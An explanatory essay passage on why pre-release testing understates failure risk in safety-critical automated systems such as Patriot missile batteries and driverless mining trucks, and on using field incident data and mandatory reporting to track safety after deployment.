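A test measures how often a system fails on inputs like those in the test, but an enemy looks for inputs that make it fail. If one radar pattern in a million caused a missile battery to overlook an attack, a hundred thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the flaw. An enemy who discovered the pattern could use it in every attack, making failure almost certain.

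War also changes operating conditions when the enemy isn't trying to deceive the system. At Dhahran, Patriot ran for far longer than its designers had expected, and in Iraq in 2003 it faced far more friendly aircraft than missiles. A test range with a few targets and working IFF equipment would not have shown either problem clearly.

Combat provides more realistic evidence, but not much of it. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft. Even if the engagements were independent, that would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. Once an enemy changes tactics, past engagements are also less useful for predicting the next one. The military can use a separate team to play the enemy during tests, but that team can only try the tactics it thinks of. Test results therefore need an expiry date more for a weapon than for a truck.

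### Learning from systems in use

Organisations can keep collecting evidence after a system is approved. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats field data as the main source for improving a safety argument after release. For instance, if a mine's safety case assumes that pickups rarely enter the trucks' paths, the mine can count how often they do and revise its precautions when the number rises.

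Minor events give a much earlier warning than deaths. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks had 64 contacts with other machines per million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trucks would have about seven contacts a week, so managers could notice a doubling within weeks. If the same fleet caused one death per ten million hours, it would cause roughly six deaths a decade, and a doubling to 12 could take many years to detect.

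But fewer minor contacts don't guarantee fewer deaths, because the two may have different causes. Somebody also has to act on the data, which the FAA failed to do in Washington.

Aviation shares the most safety information. Airlines and air traffic control organisations must report serious incidents, and investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades that reporting has been mandatory. Reporting probably helped, although aircraft, training and navigation also improved over that period. But the FAA does not appear to have published results from SMART.

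Western Australia's mining regulator publishes summaries of incidents but not the hours worked, which are needed to calculate incident rates. Mining companies publish rates but choose what to count. Militaries release some accident investigations, often with parts removed, and generally keep test results secret.

Littlewood and Strigini call the lack of records about how software performs in service a missed opportunity, and partly blame commercial secrecy. The mining industry could collect such records fairly quickly. If all 5,684 trucks that GlobalData counted in July 2026 ran without drivers for 6,000 hours a year, they would work 34 million hours a year in total. One year without a death would show that the fleet as a whole had a rate below one death per ten million hours. That average could hide a dangerous model or a bad software version, so companies would need to report hours and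 serious incidents separately for each model and version.
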